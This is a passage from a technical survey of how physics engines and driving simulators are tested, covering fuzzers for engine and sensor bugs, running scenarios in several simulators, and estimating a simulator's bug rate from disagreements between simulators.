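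- **Taichi** comes with its own compiler, which translated one instruction for unrolling loops correctly in the forward simulation and wrongly in the gradient code. The motion looked right and the gradients were wrong.
- **Warp** stores the programs it has run on the graphics processor and replays them. Replaying sometimes broke the chain of gradient calculations, so some parameters received a gradient of zero and a learning algorithm would have left them unchanged.
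- **Nimble** doubled its impulses in simultaneous collisions, as described earlier, because its solver neglected that case. Tests with one collision at a time could easily have missed the bug.
- **Brax** handled contact only at the end of each time step, even if two objects had touched partway through it.

A Brax user had independently run into the contact problem after getting poor training results. The developers called it "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators". It is the same shortcut as in the bouncing-ball example, and its effect shrinks as the time step gets smaller, so it may be a numerical error rather than a bug. PhyFu's forward oracle cannot distinguish numerical errors from bugs.

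PhyFu's download page, *A Logic Bug Detector for Physics Simulation Engines*, warns that the code may not work as expected after a major restructuring. The example run on the page, which uses 200 seeds to test simulations of balls in Taichi, takes about three minutes and finds 17 backward errors and 3 forward errors. The total equals 10% of the seeds, close to the 11% in the full campaign.

### Checks that work with friction

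Friction can only remove energy, so a limit on speed still holds where PhyFu's uniqueness property fails. SimuGuard, the tool Zhou and colleagues used on the robot benchmarks, is built on such a limit. It looks for an object that has touched something in the past 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second within one 4-millisecond step. To be flagged, the object must then travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly free or stay in violent contact with its container.

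SimuGuard makes two further checks to rule out ordinary causes of the motion. An object that falls through a height h reaches a speed of √(2gh), which is about 2 metres per second for a 20-centimetre drop. SimuGuard keeps the flag only if the object moved more than 1.5 times as fast as its fall would make it move. It also removes the flag if something the robot was pushing could have carried the object along, as when the robot's base pushes a basket with bread in it.

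Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can-and-basket task to be physically implausible. On RoboDojo, as on RoboLab, most flags were false alarms, but those with deeper reported contact were more often real. Of the flags that people checked, 8 of 62 with an overlap below 3 millimetres were real, compared with 24 of 38 with a deeper overlap.

Each rule covers only the failures that someone has thought of, and a speed limit cannot catch slow ones. On RoboLab, some objects stayed stuck to a gripper after it opened, and finding them took a separate rule: half a second after the gripper opens, an object that touches only the fingers should not travel 10 centimetres with them. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. The researchers checked 20 of those by eye, and half were real errors.

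An oracle that checks the rendered video would avoid this limitation and need no access to the engine. Li and colleagues sorted the game clips they collected into 17 categories of failure. Besides the violations of gravity and the collision failures, 28.2% of the clips showed violations of Newton's laws, such as a traffic cone that began to spin by itself, and 13.8% showed failures of anatomy or posture, such as a mechanic without a head. A missing head is more likely to come from the game's own code or artwork than from its physics engine, so many of these clips are not evidence about engines.

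The method that was right about 69.2% of the clips would be of little use for fuzzing. It caught 62% of the faulty clips but also flagged about 24% of the sound ones. If 1 run in 100 were faulty, 10,000 runs would produce about 62 correct flags and 2,360 false ones. Li and colleagues got a much better result on a second task, naming the law that a clip broke. When the prompt let Google's Gemini model write its own rules first, the model caught 79% of the faulty clips and flagged none of the 500 sound ones. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, which would mean up to 60 false flags for 79 correct ones in the same 10,000 runs. That would be workable, but an error of 2 centimetres would be much harder to see than the faults in these clips.

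### A collision sensor checked against boxes

Some simulators measure the same event in two ways, so a tester can compare the two measurements without a second simulator. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares CARLA's collision sensor with the simulator's bounding boxes, the rectangular boxes that enclose each road user. If the boxes of a car and a cyclist overlap but the sensor reports nothing, the tool records an ignored collision. To measure overlap, it divides the volume the two boxes share by the total volume they occupy, then compares the result with a threshold.

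Most fuzzers for driving software start from safe scenarios and look for a crash. ICSFuzz starts from crashes that the sensor does report, because an ignored collision probably resembles a reported one. After surveying 58 papers and two official collections of accident reports, Fu and colleagues chose six starting scenarios: running into a car ahead, running into a bicycle ahead, changing lanes, crossing an intersection, meeting a walking pedestrian, and meeting a standing one. In the first, the tested car might drive at 20 metres per second behind a car doing 10.

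The fuzzer then varies three quantities in fixed steps: the distance between the two road users when the tested car changes its behaviour (from 2 to 7 metres), the car's speed after the change (up to 50 metres per second), and its direction. It keeps going after finding an ignored collision, to map the whole region where the sensor fails, and moves on when too many of the new scenarios involve no collision.

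Fu and colleagues compared it with two variants of itself and with DriveFuzz, an existing fuzzer for driving software, to which they added the same box check. They ran each for 36 hours on CARLA 0.9.13.

| Fuzzer | Starts from | Changes to the scenario | Ignored collisions | Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICSFuzz | Reported collisions | Fixed steps | 473 | 10 |
| Variant 1 | Safe scenarios | Fixed steps | 148 | 10 |
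| Variant 2 | Reported collisions | Random | 65 | 9 |
| DriveFuzz | Safe scenarios | Guided by driving quality | 12 | 3 |

DriveFuzz was at a disadvantage because it was designed to find faults in driving software rather than simulators. The variants are a fairer comparison and suggest that the fixed steps contributed more than the choice of starting point. Fu and colleagues describe their work as the first to focus on bugs in driving simulators. *DriveFuzz* (2022) had already reported 34 bugs, including three in CARLA, but it found those three while testing driving software.

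The sensor seems more likely to miss glancing collisions than square ones. When the tested car ran into a car ahead, all collisions were reported if it changed its behaviour at a distance of 2 to 3 metres, but 35% were missed at 6 to 7 metres. In lane changes, the sensor missed 0.5% of collisions at an angle near zero and about 15% at the steepest angles.

The boxes are also least reliable for glancing contact, because they are larger than the objects inside them. If two cars have corners rounded with a radius of half a metre, the corner of each box lies about 20 centimetres outside the bodywork, so the boxes can touch at their corners while the cars are still 40 centimetres apart. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. If two cars 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide really overlap by a 20-centimetre square at one corner, the overlap measure is only a quarter of one per cent, and any threshold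 above that discards a real collision.

The consequences of each collision help distinguish real contact from overlapping boxes. In four of the ten types, all involving a bicycle or a pedestrian, the tested car knocked the other party down or sent it flying, which is hard to explain without contact. In the other six, the car only grazed the other party, so the simulation provides weaker evidence of contact. But CARLA's developers confirmed all the ignored collisions as bugs and soon fixed some of them.

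One of the faults is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Fu and colleagues withheld the entry number, but it is probably the CARLA entry mentioned earlier. If so, the fault was still present in version 0.9.15.2.

Comparing two channels can miss errors in where the simulator places the road users, because the boxes and the sensor both depend on those positions. If a car brakes too well because the tyre model is wrong, it stops short of the cyclist in both channels, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

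### One block diagram, two ways of running it

Differential testing also avoids the problem of differing equations when one program can run the same model in two ways. MathWorks's Simulink is such a program. Engineers use it to draw a control system as a diagram of connected blocks, simulate it, and generate the code that goes into cars and aircraft. Simulink simulates the blocks directly in Normal mode, but first translates some of them into machine code in Accelerator mode. Both modes should give the same results, so a difference points to a bug, even though Simulink has no complete public specification.

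The first fuzzer to use this, CyFuzz, found no new bugs. It put blocks together at random and repaired the diagram until Simulink accepted it, which worked only for small and simple diagrams. Chowdhury, Mohian and colleagues built a successor, SLforge, in *Automatically Finding Bugs in a Commercial Cyber-Physical System Development Tool Chain* (2018). They collected 391 public diagrams to learn what real ones look like, and used Simulink's documentation to extract rules for connecting blocks. When generating diagrams nested seven levels deep, SLforge produced valid ones in 90% of attempts, compared with 2% for CyFuzz.

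In about five months, SLforge led to twelve bug reports, and MathWorks confirmed ten of them, including eight new bugs. Only one of the ten came from comparing the two modes. A diagram ran in Normal mode but stopped with an error in Accelerator mode, a bug MathWorks already knew about. Seven were conflicts between Simulink and its documentation, such as a block that accepted whole numbers although the manual allowed only decimals. Chowdhury and colleagues had collected the documented rules to generate better inputs, but checking against them also found more bugs than comparing the modes did.

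A second kind of comparison keeps the mode fixed and changes the diagram in a way that should not affect its output. If C(m) is the output of diagram m in configuration C, the two tests are:

same diagram, two configurations: C(m) ≠ D(m) indicates a bug
two equivalent diagrams, same configuration: C(m) ≠ C(n) indicates a bug

*SLEMI* (Chowdhury, Shrestha and colleagues, 2020) uses the second test. It accepts differences of less than 10⁻¹⁶, which for numbers near 1 means that every bit must match. The hard part is finding changes that have no effect. In an ordinary program, a tester can delete the branch of an if-statement that never runs. In Simulink, the inactive branch still outputs a default value, often zero, and the next block may add 1 to it and pass it on. The researchers call such blocks zombies. When MathWorks rejected a report, the researchers learned that their change did have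 an effect and corrected it. SLEMI found nine confirmed bugs.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues suspected that the simple changes made by earlier tools could reach only shallow bugs. Their tool COMBAT, presented in *Detecting Simulink Compiler Bugs via Controllable Zombie Blocks Mutation* (2022), inserts a condition that is always true and fills the branch that never runs with long sequences of blocks. In one case, a signal was never negative, so COMBAT added a check that it was at least zero and put a delay block in the branch for negative values. Simulink then rejected the diagram with a timing error, although the delay could never take effect. Over four weeks, COMBAT found six bugs, SLEMI three and SLforge one. Over five months, COMBAT found 16, of which MathWorks confirmed 11 as new.

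The simulator's developer usually decides what counts as a bug. *SLGPT* (2021) used a language model to write Simulink files directly, and 13 of nearly 3,000 files crashed Simulink. In another experiment, an older release rejected a generated file as corrupt, while a newer one crashed on it. MathWorks said this was not a bug because nobody could have created the file with Simulink's own editor. That decision makes sense for engineers who draw diagrams by hand, though a tester who cares about security might disagree.

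### Fuzzers since 2025

Recent work has mostly tested the robot's software rather than the simulator. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robotics testing, describes fuzzers that falsify sensor readings, alter control parameters or generate dangerous encounters in simulation. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents a fuzzer that looks for near misses in CARLA and searches around them for crashes. Combined with DriveFuzz, it improved failure detection by up to 94%. Such tools rely on the simulator to detect failures, so they can count a collision as a near miss if CARLA's sensor doesn't register it.

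Simulation bugs are common despite this neglect. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) classified 230 of 885 bugs in robot software, about a quarter, as simulation bugs. Perception and reasoning errors accounted for 114.

*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA does not record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed in the scene. A fuzzer may therefore attribute a result to fifty pedestrians when only thirty were there, and bounding boxes do not solve this problem.

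*GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026), the most similar recent work to these tools, tests simulators of computer chips. It had a GPT-4 model write 1,000 chip designs and ran each in three simulators, Icarus Verilog, Verilator and ModelSim, so that a simulator that disagreed with the other two could be treated as the suspect. Verilator accepted several expressions that the other two rejected, and Icarus rejected a valid block that the other two accepted. Chip designers can settle such cases with a written language standard. With physics engines, the majority result can be wrong because two engines may share a simplification that the correct one doesn't make.

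The engines have been repaired piecemeal. The new threshold in PhysX 5.4.0 removed one cause of false contacts, but Zhou and colleagues found others when running PhysX on a graphics processor in RoboDojo. They have not yet traced these or fixed the sticking gripper.

### Counting what a campaign finds

A failing input that anyone can replay proves that an error exists and gives the developers a place to start. The number of failing inputs is harder to interpret because many of them can share a cause. PhyFu found 5,932 failing inputs, which had led to seven known causes when the paper appeared, and the developers were still working through the rest. The 473 ignored collisions that ICSFuzz found fall into ten types, and several types may have the same cause, since a fuzzer that changes its inputs in small steps hits the same fault repeatedly.

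The share of inputs that fail doesn't estimate the bug rate either. In the ICSFuzz experiments, the simulator and the box check stayed the same and only the search changed. For glancing collisions with a bicycle ahead, 41% of the scenarios ICSFuzz generated were ignored collisions, compared with about 2% for each of the two variants. DriveFuzz found none of this type. These figures measure how well each search concentrates on the fault, not how often the sensor fails in the traffic an engineer wants to simulate. The rate could differ again for a policy trained to avoid reported collisions, because training would favour the unreported ones.

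A fuzzing campaign that finds no bugs is weak evidence that none exist. CyFuzz found no new bugs in Simulink, but its successors, each with a better generator or a new kind of change, found more than twenty. PhyFu could run for years on an engine with the wrong gravity without reporting the error. Estimating how many bugs remain requires a statistical model of the search as well as a count of the bugs it found.

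## Running the same driving scenario in several simulators

Most engineers who generate driving scenarios are looking for faults in the driving software, not in the simulator. A search algorithm varies details such as the car's speed or the bends in the road, and keeps the variants that bring the car closest to an accident. If the simulator is wrong about a variant, the car can appear to crash even though its software is sound, which is a false alarm. An engineer who uses the same simulator to choose a plan has to worry about false successes, in which a dangerous plan appears safe.

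### False alarms and false successes

Selecting runs by their simulated results concentrates errors, whether they make a run look more dangerous or safer than it is. Suppose a simulator calculates the smallest gap between a car and a pedestrian in each of 10,000 runs. Forty runs end in a real collision, and in the others the true gap is between 0 and 4 metres. The simulator gets 20 of these safe runs wrong, making the gap 5 metres too small in ten and 5 metres too large in the other ten. Only 0.2% of all runs contain an error, but a tester who collects the simulated collisions gets 50 runs, of which 10 (20%) are false alarms. A planner who picks the run with the largest simulated gap will always pick one with an error.

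The tester can recover from simulator errors more easily, because 50 failures leave room to discard the doubtful ones, while the planner has only one winning candidate. A false alarm wastes time or leads someone to repair a fault that doesn't exist, while a false success can reach the road. Still, both searches select for simulator errors in the same way, so planners can use experiments on false alarms to get a rough idea of how much a second simulator may reject.

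### One pedestrian detector in two simulators

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) ran the same search in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. It tested PeVi, software that warns a driver about pedestrians in a zone ahead of the car but does not brake. The search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position.

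Matching the two set-ups took a two-month research visit. The researchers used the same search settings and the same PeVi model, and reduced the scene to a straight road without buildings or shadows. Some differences remained. PreScan's pedestrian is a man who swings his arms, while Pro-SiVIC's is a woman in different clothes who pumps her arms like a sprinter. Pro-SiVIC's scene also has a dirt shoulder and mountains that hide the horizon. PreScan shares its data with PeVi directly, whereas Pro-SiVIC sends a message every 40 milliseconds, and PeVi missed a fifth of these messages. To compensate, the researchers ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and took the most frequent result.

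Forty searches in each simulator produced 400 critical scenarios per simulator, in which the car hit the pedestrian or came within a metre or half a second of doing so. A critical scenario counted as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. The researchers then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other simulator.

| Found in | Re-run in | Still critical | Violations at first | Still violations |
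|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 275 of 400 | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 276 of 400 | 236 | 212 (90%) |

The share that stayed critical was 69% in both directions, but agreement on safety violations differed greatly. The simulators agreed on whether a scenario was a violation for 53% of the scenarios found in PreScan and 94% of those found in Pro-SiVIC. As with the ignored collisions in CARLA, the rate depends heavily on which inputs the search picks.

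Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 were lost because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough. Differences in detection can't have caused this, because PeVi never controls the car. A small difference in timing would be enough. At 72 km/h, a car that starts a quarter of a second late is 5 metres further back when the pedestrian steps out.

An engineer would also have drawn different conclusions from the two simulators. Borg and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules, to each set of results. The main warning sign in PreScan was a car driving faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC it was the pedestrian's direction combined with a walking speed above about 4 km/h. The only conclusion that held in both was that PeVi does badly at high speed, because every scenario found at 72 km/h or more was a violation.

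The choice of score also affects how well results carry over between simulators. Across the scenarios from Pro-SiVIC, the distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning zone differed by no more than about a metre in 87% of cases, while the time to collision differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49%. The time to collision comes from the simulated sensor and defaults to 4 seconds when the sensor doesn't detect the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues therefore recommend scores that depend as little as possible on a simulator's sensor models.

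### Digital siblings

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, used agreement between two simulators to predict failures in a digital twin, a simulator built to match one particular vehicle. The vehicle was a 1:16 scale model car called the Donkey Car. Few testers have a digital twin, so the researchers tried to predict its results with two general-purpose simulators, which they call digital siblings. BeamNG models a car as masses joined by springs, so the car can bend, while Udacity treats the car as rigid.

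They tested three neural networks that steer from camera images. A test is a road, and the car fails if it leaves its lane. The method has four steps:

1. Search separately in each simulator for roads on which the car fails.
2. Sort the roads into cells by number of turns and sharpest curvature. The resulting grid is a feature map.
3. Run each simulator's roads in the other, so that both maps contain the same roads.
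4. Multiply the two failure rates in each cell.

A cell's merged value is the product of the car's failure rates in the two simulators. If the car fails on 80% of the cell's roads in BeamNG and 50% in Udacity, the value is 0.4. If it fails on 80% in BeamNG and none in Udacity, the value is zero. The product works as a score for ranking cells, but it doesn't measure the share of roads on which the car fails in both simulators. If the car fails on half of a cell's roads in each simulator, the product is 0.25 whether those are the same roads or entirely different ones.

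Multiplying the failure rates makes sense for a tester who wants few false alarms. But if the failure rate is 80% in one simulator and zero in the other, the merged map shows no problem. Someone deciding whether the car may drive on such roads should instead multiply the success rates (0.2 × 1 = 0.2) and treat the cell as dangerous. Agreement between simulators protects against false successes only if both have to report a success.

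The researchers ran all the roads in the digital twin and measured the correlation between each map's failure rates and the twin's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They trained each network twice, once on ordinary simulated images and once on images that another network had altered to look like photographs.

| Network | Images | BeamNG | Udacity | Siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
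| Dave-2 | Simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Dave-2 | Photo-like | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur | Photo-like | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch | Photo-like | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The siblings ranked first in four of six cases, one of them by a very small margin, and last in one. Their average correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.54 for BeamNG alone and 0.47 for Udacity alone. Running every road twice therefore adds little if the tester already knows that BeamNG is the better simulator. But a tester wouldn't know this without a twin to compare against, and using both simulators avoids the risk of relying only on the worse one.

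When Biagiola and colleagues measured the car's greatest distance from the lane centre instead of pass or fail, in all six cases BeamNG on its own correlated better with the twin than the siblings did. The siblings still did at least as well as BeamNG at flagging which cells contained a failure.

### Scoring each road in two simulators

Digital siblings compare the simulators only after both searches have ended, so a search can spend hours refining a failure that occurs in only one simulator. MultiSim, the method in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, runs each road in two simulators during the search. It gives each road separate scores for how far the car strayed from the lane centre in each simulator, how much those two distances differ, and how different the road is from earlier ones.

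Suppose the car strays 2.9 metres in BeamNG and 0.4 metres in the Donkey Car simulator on road A, and 2.2 and 2.0 metres on road B. A search in BeamNG alone would prefer A. MultiSim also scores the Donkey Car result and how closely the two simulators agree, and B is better on both. But MultiSim ranks one road above another only if the first is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, so B doesn't outrank A, which has the higher BeamNG score. Roads like A can therefore stay in the search for a while, but at the end MultiSim reports only roads on which the car fails in both simulators.

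The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems: Dave-2 again, a vision transformer (ViT), and TCP, which combines camera images with planned waypoints. BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey gave them three possible pairs, each leaving one simulator for validation. They selected at most three failing roads from each failing cell and ran each road five times in the remaining simulator to allow for flakiness. They counted a failure as valid, or "simulator-agnostic", only if the car failed all five times.

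On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in a single simulator. A failure from the single-simulator search had to recur in two other simulators to count as valid, while failures from MultiSim and digital siblings had already occurred in two simulators and needed to recur in only one more. Suppose a tester finds 100 failures in one simulator, of which 47 recur in both of the others. If the tester reruns all 100 in a second simulator and drops the 33 that pass there, 47 of the remaining 67, or 70%, are valid. Discarding failures after a single-simulator search could therefore account for MultiSim's whole improvement over that search.

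The comparison with digital siblings is fairer, but the difference is small. For Dave-2, validity did not differ significantly between MultiSim and digital siblings on any of the three simulator pairs. It is also unclear what the averages cover, because the paper gives the same three figures for Dave-2 alone and for all three systems together. The abstract reports a 66% improvement over a single simulator, although 70 is only 49% more than 47. The 66% may be an average of the improvements in separate configurations, which can give a higher number.

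A rate also leaves out how many valid failures a method finds. A search in one simulator runs each road once, so it can try more roads. For Dave-2, MultiSim's best pair found 23 valid failures per search on average, which was not significantly different from the number found with any single simulator. It found more than digital siblings did with the same pair, and its largest advantage over digital siblings in the whole study was 3.4 times as many valid failures. MultiSim therefore gives little benefit, at least on Dave-2, when failures are easy to check afterwards, but it helps more when a tester has to examine each one by hand, because fewer of them are false alarms.

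### Why the best pair changed

BeamNG and Donkey were the best pair for Dave-2, with 99% valid failures, and for ViT, with 98%. For TCP, the same pair reached only 26%, and BeamNG and Udacity did best, with up to 80%. The researchers think this is because BeamNG and Donkey differ mainly in how the car moves, so agreement between them singles out control faults, while BeamNG and Udacity differ in their images, so agreement between them singles out perception faults.

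This explanation has a weakness. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine and both treat the car as rigid, so BeamNG differs from each of them in physics and in graphics. Changing the pair also changes which simulator validates the failures. Udacity validates the failures of BeamNG and Donkey, and the researchers noticed that Udacity's car can't steer as sharply as the cars in the other two. They suspect that this made Udacity look reliable as a validator, even though it produced many failures when used for search.

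Udacity's weak steering could inflate the 99%, since a validator in which the car always failed would confirm 100% of failures. The car doesn't always fail in Udacity. In a preliminary check on 16 gentler roads, it stayed in its lane in all three simulators, and on one road with three bends it failed in BeamNG and Donkey but not in Udacity. Weak steering would also fit the TCP result. TCP steers harder in bends than the other systems, which could partly make up for the weak steering, so Udacity would confirm fewer failures. Settling this would require measuring how often the car fails in Udacity on roads where it passes in both BeamNG and Donkey.

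### Predicting disagreement

To avoid wasting simulations on roads where the two simulators would disagree, the researchers trained a classifier to predict disagreement from the shape of the road. For Dave-2, they used 580 roads on which BeamNG and Donkey agreed and 572 on which they disagreed. Half of the searches that produced these roads rewarded disagreement instead of agreement. The best classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. During a new search, MultiSim skips any road whose predicted chance of disagreement exceeds 70%.

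| System | Valid failures without / with classifier | Valid share without / with classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | 23.0 / 25.3 | 98.5% / 92.9% |
| ViT | 15.5 / 15.8 | 98.1% / 97.9% |
| TCP | 4.1 / 8.3 | 25.9% / 44.3% |

The paper reports an average improvement of about 38%, nearly all of it from TCP, where the number of valid failures doubled from a low base. For the other two systems, the pair already agreed with the validator so often that the classifier had little left to improve.

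The predicted disagreements lie mostly between the cells where the car fails and those where it passes. On these borderline roads, a harmless difference of a few centimetres can change whether the car passes, so skipping them removes a lot of noise but may also remove some real, marginal failures. For someone hunting simulator bugs, a disagreement on an easy road is much more interesting. For example, the car often moved into the left lane on the second-to-last stretch of road in BeamNG, but not in Udacity or Donkey. The researchers think the network may have been reacting to the way BeamNG draws the end of the road.

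### A cheap simulator and an accurate one

Unlike the methods above, which treat the simulators as equals, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) pairs a fast, simplified simulator with a slow, detailed one and takes the detailed one as the reference. When the car fails only in the fast simulator, the search wastes effort on a false alarm. The researchers consider it worse to miss a failure, which happens when a tester relies on the fast simulator and the car fails only in the detailed one.

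SimFusion first runs a sample of scenarios in both a fast simulator and an accurate one, then trains a classifier to estimate the probability that their verdicts will agree. During the search, it sends a scenario to the fast simulator if that probability is above 0.8, and otherwise to the accurate one. The researchers tried this on two driving systems that also run on research vehicles. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian and react to a car cutting in, with CARLA as the accurate simulator. FrenetiX had to change lanes on a highway, with BeamNG as the accurate simulator. The fast simulators give the driving system the true positions of other road users instead of sensor data, and took between a quarter and just over half as long per test as the accurate ones.

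In the training sample, the two verdicts agreed on 78.5% of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX scenarios. This agreement is little reason to trust the low-fidelity simulator, because almost all of it was on passes and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. Two unrelated simulators that each failed 12% of scenarios at random would agree on 79% (0.88² + 0.12²) and would both fail on 1.4%. According to the paper's precision figures, fewer than one in ten failures in the low-fidelity simulator recurred in the accurate one. These figures also imply that false alarms were more common than missed failures, although the main text says the opposite.

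SimFusion nevertheless found the most failures in a fixed amount of time. The table counts a failure only if it also occurred in the accurate simulator. The surrogate method replaces some simulator runs with statistical predictions of their results.

| Scenario | Cheap only | Accurate only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
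| Highway | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the accurate simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. It still ran about three fifths of its scenarios in the accurate simulator. Collecting the training data for Autoware took another 7.4 hours. Spreading that time over six searches raises SimFusion's time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate method.

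Most of SimFusion's improvement on the highway scenario seems to come from mixing in a simulator that needs less compute, rather than from the classifier that chooses between simulators. The researchers attribute the gains to the classifier because SimFusion found 17% more failures for Autoware and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that chose the simulator at random. But those percentages are small next to the total gain. On the highway scenario, SimFusion found 44 failures and the accurate simulator alone found 16, while the 22% figure implies that random choice found about 36.

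Sorokin and colleagues also reran some of the scenarios that had passed in the less accurate simulator and that SimFusion had therefore never sent to the accurate one. Of those they reran, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the highway scenarios failed in the accurate simulator. The method is therefore much better suited to finding failures than to deciding which plans are safe. A tester collecting failures can miss some because the search finds plenty of others, but for a planner, each missed failure would be an unsafe plan counted as a success.

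### Failing in a simulator and failing on a road

MultiSim counts a failure as valid if it recurs in another simulator. The researchers assume that a failure in all three simulators indicates a true defect in the driving system, but they didn't test this on a road. The assumption is plausible for many failures, since a network that misreads a bend in three different renderings may well misread it in a fourth. It is weaker where the simulators make the same mistake, and all three were deliberately given the same simple scenery of asphalt, green grass and sunny weather.

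Dismissing a failure because it appears in only one simulator is also risky. If a car skids off a bend only in BeamNG, BeamNG may have a bug, or it may be the only one of the three simulators with physics detailed enough to show the skid. MultiSim treats such a failure as invalid, but SimFusion counts it as genuine in its highway tests, where BeamNG is the reference.

Digital siblings come closer to an external check, because earlier research compared the Donkey Car twin with the physical model car and found that their steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions. This is evidence that the twin steers realistically on average, but two cars can use the same mix of steering angles and still leave the road at different bends. Someone would have to build a sample of the failing roads and drive the model car on them to find out how many simulator-agnostic failures are real.

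## Estimating the bug rate from discrepancies

The bug rate of a simulator, also called its contamination rate, is the share of inputs on which the simulator is wrong by enough to change a decision. It depends on where the inputs come from and on how large an error matters, so a tester has to state both. For an output that is a number, such as a stopping distance, the definition is:

bug rate = probability that |simulated value − correct value| > δ, for an input drawn from P

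Here P is the input distribution and δ is the error threshold. Suppose a simulator gets the stopping distance wrong by more than 10 centimetres in 8% of ordinary town driving, and by more than a metre in 0.2% of it. The bug rate is then 8% for an engineer who leaves a margin of 10 centimetres and 0.2% for one who leaves a metre. Neither figure applies to driving on ice, which has a different P. A pass-or-fail verdict needs no δ, because it is either right or wrong.

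When two engines use different contact models, the only shared standard for a "correct" verdict is the physical outcome. By that standard, a deliberate simplification is also an error if it reverses the verdict. A bug rate estimated by comparing PhysX with MuJoCo therefore includes both bugs and harmful simplifications.

The bug rate is also different from the number of bugs. One bug that causes wrong results on 2% of inputs raises the rate far more than a hundred bugs that each affect one input in a million, which together affect at most 0.01%. People who use a simulator mostly need the rate, while its developers also want to know how many bugs remain.

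The idea has a formal ancestor in statistics. In 1964 Peter Huber described data in which a small fraction ε of the measurements is contaminated:

observed distribution = (1 − ε)·F + ε·G

F is the distribution of ordinary measurements, and G can be any distribution. For a simulator, F corresponds to routine inaccuracy, G to the rare large errors and ε to the bug rate. Huber wanted estimates that stay accurate under contamination. If F is a normal distribution and ε is 1%, G can shift the mean by any amount, but it can shift the median by only about 0.013 standard deviations. An engineer who picks the highest of many scores is doing the opposite of taking the median, because G affects the highest score most.

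### Two simulators and one equation

Suppose two simulators each give a pass-or-fail verdict on the same inputs. Simulator 1 is wrong at a rate e₁, simulator 2 at a rate e₂, and both are wrong on the same input at a rate b. With only two possible verdicts, the simulators disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. Simulator 1 is the only one wrong on a share e₁ − b of inputs, and simulator 2 on a share e₂ − b. The disagreement rate is the sum:

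d = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived the same identity for classifiers, such as programs that decide whether a phrase names a city, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. The method is attractive because a tester can measure d without knowing any correct verdicts. But the identity relates d to three unknown numbers, so d alone can't determine them.

Since b can't be negative, e₁ + e₂ is at least d, and at least one of the simulators has an error rate of d/2 or more. There is no corresponding upper limit. If the simulators disagree on 20 inputs out of 1,000 and are both wrong on another 100, the error rates add up to 22% while d is only 2%. The identity does imply that the two error rates differ by at most d. If a tester checks one simulator against physical measurements and finds it wrong on 1% of inputs, then a simulator that disagrees with it on 2% is wrong on at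 most 3%.

Even the lower limit can be informative. In the training samples that Sorokin and colleagues collected for SimFusion, the fast and the accurate simulator disagreed on 21.5% of the Autoware scenarios and 37.7% of the FrenetiX scenarios. So at least one simulator in the Autoware pair must have given the wrong verdict on at least about 11% of scenarios, and at least one in the FrenetiX pair on at least about 19%. Flakiness may explain some of the disagreement, since random failures also raise d.

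Getting an estimate instead of a limit takes an assumption about b. If the two simulators make errors independently, b equals e₁ × e₂, and if their rates are also equal, the identity becomes:

d = 2e(1 − e)

A disagreement rate of 2% then gives e = 1.01%, barely more than half of d, because independent errors at that rate coincide on only one input in 10,000. Sampling error affects the estimate more than these coincidences do. If a tester sees 20 disagreements in 1,000 random inputs, the 95% confidence interval for d is 1.2% to 3.1%, which puts e between about 0.6% and 1.6%. Errors that the simulators share would raise the true rate above these estimates.

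### Adding a third simulator

With three simulators there are three pairs, and so three disagreement rates for three unknown error rates. If the errors are independent, each pair satisfies an equation of the same form:

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)
1 − 2d₁₃ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₃)
1 − 2d₂₃ = (1 − 2e₂)(1 − 2e₃)

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only e₁:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃)

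Suppose the pairs disagree on 2.96%, 5.9% and 6.8% of inputs. The right-hand side is 0.9408 × 0.882 / 0.864 = 0.9604, and its square root is 0.98, so e₁ is 1%. The same steps give 2% for simulator 2 and 5% for simulator 3. The equations have a second solution in which the simulators are wrong on 99%, 98% and 95% of inputs, and the tester has to rule it out by assuming each simulator is right on more than half of inputs.

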